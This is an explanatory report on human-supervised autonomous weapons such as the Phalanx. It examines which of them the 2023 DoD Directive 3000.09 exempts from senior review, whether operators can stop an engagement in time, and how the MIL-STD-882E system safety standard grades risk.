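# Human-supervised autonomous weapons: when they skip senior review, and whether a person can stop them in time

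## What a human-supervised autonomous weapon is

A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than four decades, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle shot by shot. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on American warships. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea, to shoot down missiles and aircraft that get past a ship's other defences. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft. The Navy has since adapted the gun for other uses, and NAVSEA, its ship-systems command, lists a land-based version for shooting down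 rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs.

A sailor runs the gun from a control panel, usually in the room where the crew manages the ship's battle. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer program works out which radar contact is a threat, opens fire and judges the result without any action by the sailor, who can use a manual override to take the gun off a target. In manual mode, the same radar and program run only as far as a "recommend fire" signal, and the gun does not fire unless the sailor fires it. Almost all the difficulties with supervised weapons come from automatic mode, because the gun can fire if the sailor does nothing.

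### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a missile is flying towards the ship. The radar detects an object, and the system links successive radar returns into a track with a speed and a heading. A person or a program then has to identify the track as hostile, friendly or neutral. The next steps are deciding to fire, firing, and assessing whether it worked and whether to fire again. Strictly, an *engagement* is one use of force against one target or group of targets, from the decision to fire until the force takes effect. Many mistakes start in the steps before the engagement.

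Identification is the difficult step. The U.S. Army, in its air defence manual of December 2020, calls it a highly complex task and notes that friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft. Crews therefore use "hostile criteria", which allow them to declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in a posture to attack, or fails to send a friendly identification code. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their flight path is distinctive. When crews cannot positively identify a contact, they use its location, altitude, heading and timing. Each of these judgements is an inference from partial evidence, whether a person or a computer makes it. If the inference is wrong and the rest of the system works perfectly, the result is an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack.

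According to the Navy training text, less than a minute passes between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it.

A human-supervised autonomous weapon normally stops firing on its own. An older Department of Defense description, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists "cease fire" among the functions that the gun performs automatically, along with tracking and firing. The human supervisor's ability to stop the weapon is for cases in which the program has engaged the wrong target or keeps firing when it shouldn't.

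### Where the person stands

In manual mode, the Phalanx fires only when a person approves the shot. In automatic mode, it fires without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With some weapons, the person has no role after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours until it detects signals that match a stored library of enemy radars, then home in on the source and attack. A person decides to use force by launching it there, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it hits.

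People usually describe the human's role in using a weapon as "in the loop" (approving each shot), "on the loop" (watching, with the power to veto) or "out of the loop" (absent after launch). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these labels, in order, to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

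The labels are useful, but they have misled people who should know the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Gregory Allen replied in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the policy contains no such requirement and that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it.

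That policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (the Directive), which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. The 2012 version used "human-supervised" instead of "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the revision also defines an operator as a person,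 so the change seems to be one of wording.

Under these definitions, a human-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon, although the three loop labels suggest it falls between semi-autonomous and autonomous. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on whether a person picks the target, regardless of whether anyone can stop the weapon. The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target before launch, even if nobody can call the missile back afterwards. A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous because the program picks the target, even with a sailor at the override the whole time.

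The classification depends on how a military chooses to operate a weapon, not on how technically sophisticated the weapon is. Allen points out that neither definition mentions machine learning, and that ordinary software is enough for a high degree of autonomy in some jobs, with the Harpy as his example. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, describes the Altius drone from the defence company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", since the drone can fly the entire mission by itself and the operator can intervene. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. If so, crews have been operating a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of procedure could make it autonomous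 without any change to the drone.

The border also depends on what counts as a person selecting a target. Under the 2023 Directive, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "tanks of this model" is too broad. *Just Security* describes a drone swarm sent after a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that anyone has selected those tanks. The published definitions do not settle the question.

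Air defence commanders already use vetoes to control human crews. In what the U.S. Army calls centralised control, a firing unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the unit and steps in by exception, which is faster but means the unit fires unless someone objects in time. (A third mode, "autonomous operations", refers to a human crew that has lost contact with headquarters, not to a computer-controlled weapon.) According to the Army's manual, centralised control lowers the chance of hitting friendly aircraft, while decentralised control raises the chance of engaging a hostile one as soon as it comes within range. There is little reason to think this trade-off disappears when a program replaces the crew.

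### What "stop" can mean

A supervisor who wants to stop a weapon may want one of several things, and air defence crews have separate orders for them.

The mildest way to intervene is to prevent the next shot. The U.S. Army uses "cease fire", or "cease engagement", to order a unit to stop the firing sequence against a target, but missiles already in the air may still intercept it. "Engage hold" is narrower. It applies only to Patriot and THAAD, two American missile defence systems, and prevents a system in automatic mode from automatically engaging one specified target. Missiles already in flight continue under this order too. Both orders usually serve to avoid wasting missiles on a target that another shot is already dealing with. Stopping a missile already heading for a friendly aircraft requires a stronger measure.

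The stronger order is "hold fire", an emergency command that the Army uses mainly to protect friendly aircraft and to avoid hitting neutral ones. Crews must then keep missiles already in flight from intercepting, "if technically possible". *Appendix A Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, a list of standard radio words in a Navy flight-training textbook, includes the destruction of missiles in flight without that qualification. The qualification matters because a crew may be able to divert or destroy a missile that still takes commands from the ground, but cannot do either to a bullet. Stopping a gun like the Phalanx can therefore only mean firing no more rounds.

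The last option is to switch the whole system off. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive requires that trained operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Switching everything off is often the most harmful way to intervene, because it also stops the engagements the system was handling correctly. If the ship is under attack, whatever the gun was protecting is left exposed, so a supervisor who isn't sure anything has gone wrong has good reason to hesitate.

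The 2023 definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to "intervene and terminate engagements". It does not specify which of these stops the weapon must offer, so they vary by weapon.

Supervision protects people only when the time to stop is shorter than the time to harm. The *time to stop* runs from the first sign of an error until the weapon has ceased to do harm. It includes noticing the sign, working out what it means, deciding, reaching the control, and whatever the weapon still does before the order takes effect, such as the flight of a munition that nobody can recall. The *time to harm* runs from the same first sign until unacceptable damage has occurred. A crew may be able to refuse the next shot quickly but have no way to recall the last one, so the same weapon can pass this test for one kind of stop and fail it for another.

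Some errors are hard for a supervisor to notice. If the screen shows a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, a supervisor who trusts the screen will think the weapon is working properly. Even when there are signs of an error, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends or does despite contrary evidence, can delay the supervisor in stopping the weapon.

A supervised weapon is one that operators can stop even when the weapon system fails. But the Pentagon's 2023 Directive lists causes of failure that include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). Several of these can distort the supervisor's view of events or disrupt the link that carries the order to stop, so the fault that makes intervention necessary may also prevent it.

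### Why the veto matters

Under American policy, that veto helps determine whether a weapon needs a *senior review*, which is approval by top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Most new autonomous weapons need one. An *exemption* frees a category of weapon from this review, but not from testing or legal review. (A *waiver* is a decision to skip the review, for urgent military need, for a weapon that would otherwise have to pass it.) Certain supervised weapons are exempt when they defend against *materiel targets*, meaning equipment such as missiles, drones or vehicles rather than people. The exemption has other conditions too, but without a person who can override it, the same gun doing the same job would need the review.

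The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases covers attacks that leave very little time to respond, and *saturation attacks*, in which so many weapons arrive at once that they could overwhelm the defence. Both are good reasons to let a machine fire without waiting for permission, but a supervisor then has the least time to look at any one target.

The Pentagon may soon rely more on human monitoring than it does now. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). In the new text, the Pentagon anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In a memorandum the same month,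 the president ordered the Pentagon to review and update the Directive within 90 days.

Lighter review for these defensive weapons is sensible if the person supervising one can reliably end a bad engagement, such as an attack on the wrong target, before it does unacceptable damage. In that case, delaying the weapon for a fuller review would only leave crews exposed. If the supervisor can't stop it in time, the exemption rests partly on a safeguard that is missing when something goes wrong.

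## The US directive: which supervised weapons skip senior review

The 2023 Directive still appears to be in force, although its replacement is overdue. The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 90-day deadline for an update, which passed in early September. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, he also ordered yearly reviews after that to keep the policy current with AI. Officials were still revising the 2023 text later in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper's summary of a Washington Post story. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. The update is more likely unfinished than finished and unreleased, because the Pentagon released both earlier versions of the Directive, although it did finish its targeting doctrine in April without releasing it.

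The Department of Defense issued the previous directive in November 2012 and amended it in 2017, mainly to update titles and references. The 2023 text that replaced it kept most of the 2012 policy, but some of the changes widened the group of supervised weapons that skip senior review.

### What makes a weapon operator-supervised

The exemptions for defensive guns and missiles apply only to operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. In the 2023 version, the Department of Defense defines these as autonomous weapons designed to let operators step in and end engagements, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before "unacceptable levels of damage ...". The wording in the 2012 version was almost the same.

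The failure clause is the demanding part of the definition, because operators must still be able to end an engagement when the program that picks targets has gone wrong or the screen has frozen. A strict reading would require a control that doesn't depend on the parts most likely to fail, such as a switch that cuts power to the gun. But the definition contains no such technical requirement.

The definition also doesn't specify a number of seconds, a required success rate or a test that a weapon must pass to count as supervised, and the Directive doesn't define "unacceptable" damage. A weapon qualifies if it was designed to let operators stop it, even if a tired crew would not manage to do so in time. A military service could therefore classify a gun as supervised based on an override control and a plausible account of how the crew would use it.

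### Who approves the other weapons

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can block it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Under the 2012 version of the directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to approve each weapon, and the three officials were the same at both stages.

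The first approval isn't needed until a weapon is about to enter formal development. For a major programme, that stage begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work. For smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review, once the technology has matured. By then engineers have a design and may well have a prototype. The second approval is needed before fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Fielding includes prototypes, so a service can't avoid the second approval by sending a weapon into combat and calling it a prototype.

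Before formal development, the officials must verify seven things:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon completes engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise ends them or gets an operator's input before going on.
- The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.
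- Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity keep failures and their consequences to a minimum.
- The programme has plans for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon.
- If the weapon uses AI, the programme has plans to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Officials make seven more checks before fielding, and these require results as well as plans. Tests must have covered the weapon's performance under realistic conditions. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training that explains the limits of the weapon's autonomy, and an interface with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The programme must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data or use that could lead to failures,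 and the lawyers must have finished their full review.

The 2012 version had five checks before development and six before fielding. The 2023 version added the checks on risks to non-targets, AI, rapid reprogramming and monitoring. None of the fourteen current checks requires measuring how quickly an operator can stop the weapon. The officials could demand that measurement when assessing human judgement, but a programme could satisfy the list as written without it.

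A working group, also added in 2023, supports the three officials. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and operational test offices and from the Joint Staff (DefenseScoop, 2023). The group also advises any service that asks whether a particular weapon needs senior review. Scharre (2023), who annotated the changes for the Washington think tank CNAS, listed supporting the review process as one of the group's main purposes.

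The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in reviews may request the waiver. The 2023 Directive has no time limit on a waiver and no requirement to announce one.

In the 2012 version, the waiver could not remove the legal review. The Pentagon dropped that exception in 2023, but the change probably did not seriously loosen the rules. The waiver now covers the section on senior review, including its legal checks, and the paragraph that makes senior review compulsory. It does not cover the general testing rules or a separate paragraph that requires each service to conduct a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it acquires or modifies.

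### The four exemptions

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because a person selects the target. In 2023 the Pentagon limited this exemption to weapons with no mode designed to work autonomously. A drone that normally waits for an operator to choose a target, but also has a mode for selecting and attacking targets on its own, therefore needs review unless another exemption covers that mode.

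The flowchart in the same document has a looser version of this condition. It exempts a weapon from senior review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Suppose a company builds in an autonomous mode and the service promises to leave it off. Under the main text, the weapon needs review because it has that mode, but an official following the flowchart could reasonably exempt it. The main text presumably takes precedence, since the flowchart is there only to "help determine" the answer. The choice between the two wordings could decide whether review is required for a weapon like the Altius drone that Just Security describes, which can fly a whole mission alone but whose crews reportedly make the final decision to attack.

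The Pentagon also removed a 2012 rule that required makers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to design them so that they would not start choosing their own targets if the communications link failed. Much of the rule's effect survives, because a weapon designed to make that switch has an autonomous mode and so falls outside the exemption. But the old rule was a design requirement, and it covered accidental switches as well as planned ones.

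The exemption for defending people covers the Phalanx and weapons like it. Five conditions have to hold together:

- The weapon is operator-supervised.
- It selects and engages materiel targets.
- It is there for "local defense".
- It intercepts attempted attacks that are time-critical or meant to saturate the defence.
- It protects either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board.

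In 2012 the exemption for platforms covered only "onboard defense". The Pentagon added "networked defense" in 2023, so the exemption can now cover a launcher that protects a ship or base somewhere else. It still uses the phrase "local defense", but the Directive doesn't specify how far away a weapon can be and still count as local. The glossary doesn't define "local defense", "time-critical" or "saturation". With networking, the weapon, the people it protects and its supervisor may also be in three different places, in which case the supervisor sees only what the network delivers.

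The limit on targets also changed. Under the 2012 version, a supervised weapon in this role could engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". In 2023 the Pentagon replaced that exception with a rule that the weapon may attack only materiel. The result is the same in most cases, and a gun that selects people is outside the exemption under both versions. The newer wording is a little narrower, since a building, for instance, is not a person but may not count as materiel. The term is defined in a separate Pentagon dictionary, not in the Directive.

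Neither wording protects people inside a target. An aircraft is equipment even with a pilot in it, and a weapon that selects aircraft is not selecting humans in the ordinary sense. A supervised missile battery that attacks crewed aircraft by itself can therefore qualify for the exemption. The limit to materiel would not protect the crew of a friendly aircraft that the battery mistakes for a hostile one.

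The 2023 version of the directive exempted from senior review supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. They would have needed review under the 2012 version, which exempted supervised weapons only if they defended crewed platforms or manned installations. The new exemption is easier to meet than the one for defending people. The weapon must be operator-supervised, target materiel and defend a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel on operational deployment. The incoming attack does not have to be time-critical or a saturation attack, and the exemption does not include the words "local defense".

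This is strange, because the usual reason for letting a weapon fire without an operator's approval is that people may die during the delay. With an uncrewed boat, the navy may lose only the boat. Yet the boat's gun can skip senior review even for use against a slow threat, when an operator would have time to decide. The Directive doesn't explain why, though there may be a practical reason, since one operator may be watching many vehicles at once and an enemy could easily pick them off.

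The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming a drone's radio. It is the only exemption that covers autonomous weapons with no supervisor. In 2012 the Pentagon gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. Only some forms qualified because the 2012 glossary also counted anti-radiation weapons as electronic attack, and those can destroy a radar and kill the people beside it. The Pentagon dropped both the example and the glossary entry in 2023. The exemption depends on the kind of force the weapon applies, and it is unclear how officials should treat indirect harm, such as a jammed drone falling on somebody.

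The Directive doesn't cover some weapons, including cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Allen's CSIS commentary lists cyber weapons as exempt, but that understates their exclusion, because the Directive's testing and training rules don't apply to them either.

The 2023 text does not specify who decides that a weapon is exempt. The services must submit weapons that need senior review, so in effect each service makes the first judgement about its own weapons. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure the Pentagon's purchasing rules require a written record of the decision, before formal development and again before fielding. The working group gives an opinion only if asked. If a service wrongly concludes that its operators can stop a weapon in time, the Directive has no step at which the three senior officials would routinely find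 out.

### What an exempt weapon still has to pass

An exempt weapon goes through the Pentagon's ordinary process for buying weapons, and most of the Directive still applies to it. The service must verify the weapon's hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Lawyers must check that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The service must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement and use the weapon with care, and the interface must give them clear feedback on what the weapon is doing.

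The directive also requires weapons to be designed to complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. The 2012 version contained only the time limit, and the Pentagon added the area and other operational limits in 2023. A drone interceptor that has chased its target past the edge of the defended zone would have to break off or get an operator's input. The rule offers less protection against mistaken identity. If a gun fires at a friendly helicopter within the intended time and area, only the supervisor is left to stop it.

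Most of these duties, which apply to every weapon, resemble the checks in the senior review, though none exactly matches its check on risks to non-targets. An exempt weapon therefore mainly avoids scrutiny by senior officials outside the service that wants it.

The remaining safeguards are only as good as the people carrying them out. In 2023 the Pentagon wrote its AI ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy into the Directive, and these bind exempt weapons that use AI. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense that including these policies was part of the motivation for it. (They don't affect every weapon. An unnamed official told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that not all autonomous weapons will use AI.)

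In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said that their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The division that helps staff understand the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that a written duty to follow the principles guarantees much by itself.

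The Pentagon is also speeding up the ordinary checks for weapons that shoot down drones, some of which are likely candidates for the exemption for defending bases. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under it, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will issue interim or conditional approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk, so that units can start using the system. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

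The memorandum does not change the Directive's exemptions, but there is now less time for testing, safety review and legal review. A weapon that skips senior review depends on those checks to catch mistakes. There is a case for hurrying, since a base without a working defence is exposed to drones now.

### Five imagined systems

The 2023 flowchart has four yes-or-no questions, and a single yes sends the weapon to ordinary acquisition approval:

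- Has an earlier senior review already covered the weapon, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it a supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it a supervised anti-materiel weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel?

If every answer is no, the weapon needs senior review. The table applies these questions to five invented weapons and gives the result under the 2012 rules for comparison. Unless otherwise noted, each weapon is an autonomous gun with an operator who can override it.

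| Imagined system | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship, used against missiles and drones | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same gun on an uncrewed boat | Senior review | Exempt |
| Base gun that can also target people | Senior review if the gun selects the people; apparently exempt if an operator does | Senior review if the gun selects the people; unclear if an operator does |
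| Gun at an unstaffed radar site | Senior review | Senior review |
| Exempt gun given a new set of targets | Exempt if the new use stays within an exemption | Exempt if the new use stays within an exemption |

The crewed ship is the easy case because the gun protects people on board, and the missiles it fires at are materiel and leave little time to respond. The case is harder if the crew also lets the gun fire by itself at small boats. A boat is materiel even with people in it, but the Directive doesn't settle whether one that is still several minutes away counts as a time-critical attack.

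Moving the gun to an uncrewed boat changes the result under the 2012 version but not under the 2023 one. The operator is now somewhere else and needs a working link to stop the gun. The definition requires a design that lets operators intervene even when the weapon system fails, and the Directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a gun that keeps firing after the link drops, with no other way for anyone to stop it, is not operator-supervised and needs review. A service could argue that the design does provide an override and that the link will usually work. The text sets no standard for how reliable the link has to be.

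Whether the base gun needs senior review depends on who selects the human targets. If the program can pick out a person and fire, the answer to all four questions is no and the gun needs review. If the gun fires by itself only at drones and an operator has to select any human target, each use looks exempt on its own: the drone defence fits the exemption for bases, and firing at a person whom an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. But the semi-autonomous exemption does not cover a weapon that also has an autonomous mode, and the exemption for bases covers only attacks on materiel. Read literally, the directive therefore requires senior review for a gun that combines the two uses. Officials might well decide that this was never the intention, and the 2012 version had no clause excluding weapons with an autonomous mode.

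The gun at the unstaffed radar site seems to need senior review, because the site has no personnel and a radar station is not a vehicle. If the same radar sat on a driverless truck, the gun defending it could be exempt. It's hard to see what difference in risk would justify this. The gun at the fixed site might also be exempt, because the Directive does not settle whether a weekly visit by technicians makes the site an installation "with personnel". If the radar feeds the defences of a staffed base nearby, a military service could also argue that the gun is part of that base's networked defence.

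Suppose a gun that defends a base against drones is exempt from senior review, and engineers change its software so that it also attacks cruise missiles. If the gun had passed a senior review, it would need another one if a substantial change to its targets or algorithms took it outside the scope of the approval. But this gun was never reviewed, so it only has to keep fitting the exemption, which it does because cruise missiles, like drones, are materiel. An exempt weapon can therefore change a great deal over successive updates without senior officials looking at it, though it would need review if the new targets were people.

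Even then, a software update may not involve anything resembling formal development, so the approval before fielding would probably be the relevant one. Separately, commanders in the field may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without specific approval.

### The dispute over the loopholes

Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that the revision did not radically alter the 2012 policy and kept some of its "significant loopholes". It singled out the waiver, which lets officials skip the senior review on grounds such as urgent military need. Several advocates and experts were more positive, telling Breaking Defense (2023) that the flowchart and the working group had turned a vague process into one that people could follow, though they agreed that the Pentagon had not added major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

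The main argument for the Pentagon's exemption of defensive weapons is that armed forces have relied on them for decades. American warships had carried the Phalanx for more than thirty years before the first version of the Directive. If three of the Pentagon's busiest officials had to approve every new gun of that kind twice, crews could wait longer for protection against missiles that are already a threat. Before the revision, Horowitz took a similar view of the policy as a whole, saying in an interview cited by Allen that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound".

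The waiver is probably a smaller problem than the exemptions, because the deputy secretary has to grant it and there has to be an urgent need. A service can use an exemption without the deputy secretary's approval or an urgent need, but it has to keep a record of why the weapon qualifies. The weapon then skips both senior approvals for as long as it stays in the exempt category.

The long record is good evidence about the weapons that have been in use. It is weaker evidence for the exemption, which covers a whole category and applies to a gun with untried software just as it does to the Phalanx. It is hardly relevant to the uncrewed vehicles that the Pentagon added in 2023, where the supervisor may be far away. Decades of use also don't rule out mistakes, and judging whether supervision has worked requires checking whether anyone managed to stop a weapon when it picked the wrong target.

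## What counts as unacceptable damage

The time to harm ends when damage becomes unacceptable, so whether a crew stopped a weapon in time depends on how much damage counts as unacceptable. If a single death is unacceptable, time runs out when the first burst hits a crewed aircraft. If damage is unacceptable only when it outweighs the good the weapon is doing, a gun that protects several hundred sailors might destroy a helicopter without causing unacceptable damage.

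The Department of Defense's 2023 Directive doesn't define how much damage is unacceptable. The closest text is the glossary entry for an unintended engagement, which includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what fits the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and the commander's intent. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time, was nearly the same but covered only force "resulting in damage". Under the 2023 wording, a shot at the wrong aircraft counts as an unintended engagement even if it misses.

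Two of those three limits change from one operation to the next, so the same gun could cause acceptable damage under one commander and unacceptable damage under another.

The entry for "failure" has a similar gap. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Pentagon adds that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing, which is reasonable because a weapon that never fires cannot protect anyone. The Pentagon therefore accepts some unintended engagements, but it does not say how many.

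Somebody could set a level of unacceptable damage. The Directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it doesn't link those thresholds to what a supervisor must be able to prevent. When a service uses an exemption, the record it keeps doesn't have to state how much damage the weapon's operators are supposed to prevent. So the level may stay undefined until after the weapon is fielded, when a commander issues orders for a particular operation or a supervisor has to decide in seconds. Outsiders can't easily check what guidance commanders now receive, because the new material on reducing civilian harm is in the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, according to NDTV.

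The Directive does refer designers to a document with actual thresholds, the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Exempt weapons have to follow it too.

### Severity, probability and a signature

Engineers use MIL-STD-882E to find hazards in military equipment of every kind and to reduce the risks. In the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the full text of the standard, a "mishap" is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake fits that description. Engineers first grade how bad the mishap could be, and any one of the criteria is enough to put it in a category:

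| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

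The top category, catastrophic, has no upper limit. It includes the loss of a fighter with one pilot, an airliner with two hundred passengers, or an empty drone that costs $10 million to replace. Environmental damage has a parallel scale.

These thresholds come from the 2012 text. The current edition, according to a standards catalogue, is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Hales (2023) reviewed the amendments in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* and listed none to the tables, so the thresholds very probably still apply. A new edition could change them. By October 2024 a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and in *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) described plans for a new edition if the group recommended one. Programmes can also use their own tables with formal approval.

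Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is. "Occasional" means likely to happen sometime in the life of one item. "Remote" means unlikely but possible for one item, though across a whole fleet people can reasonably expect it to happen. "Improbable" is generally less than one in a million. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
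|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the standard, a potentially fatal hazard rates at least medium unless it is eliminated, and training, doctrine and warnings don't count as elimination. A supervisor may make it less likely that the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft, but as long as the gun can do so, the hazard still rates medium or higher.

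An official then has to accept the risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. NDIA (2014), an American defence industry association, published slides with the Pentagon's acquisition rules of November 2013, which set out who signs:

- The service's acquisition executive, its senior purchasing official, accepts high risks.
- An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks.
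- The programme manager accepts medium and low risks.

A representative of the people who will use or be exposed to the system must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The ranks required to accept these risks may have changed since 2013, because the safety standard doesn't set them and Change 1 refers to the Pentagon's 5000 series of acquisition instructions.

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the right official is willing to accept without further measures. That is nearly as circular as the Directive, but it does leave a written record of who accepted the risk. The programme must log each hazard, its risk level, the measures against it and the acceptance. If accidents or user reports later show the risk is higher than people thought, someone has to accept it again.

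Before an exempt gun is fielded, then, there should be a written judgement about the danger of it hitting the wrong aircraft. That judgement covers risk over the life of the weapon, but it doesn't specify when a supervisor should intervene. All three accepting officials also work on the buying side, and even the most senior belongs to the service that wants the gun.

The standard also gives low priority to safeguards that depend on people. Its first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by design changes that make it less severe or less likely, engineered features that interrupt the accident, and then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last, and programmes should avoid relying on those alone when the result could be catastrophic or critical. A supervisor with an override is hard to place in this ranking, because the switch is an engineered feature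 but does nothing until a trained person notices a warning and presses it. An engineer could reasonably put most of that safeguard in the bottom two ranks.

### Whether anyone has time to step in

The risk table doesn't work well for software. Engineers can often estimate from past failures how frequently a valve will stick, but they have no comparable record for a new piece of targeting code. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with a grade for how much control the program has and whether anything can catch its mistakes. There are five software control categories:

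- **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous hardware, and there is no planned way to detect a fault and step in safely before the accident.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the fault and intervene. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues a command that a person or another control must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard. Some software that only supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here, if it has similar safeguards.
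- **Influential:** the software supplies safety information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
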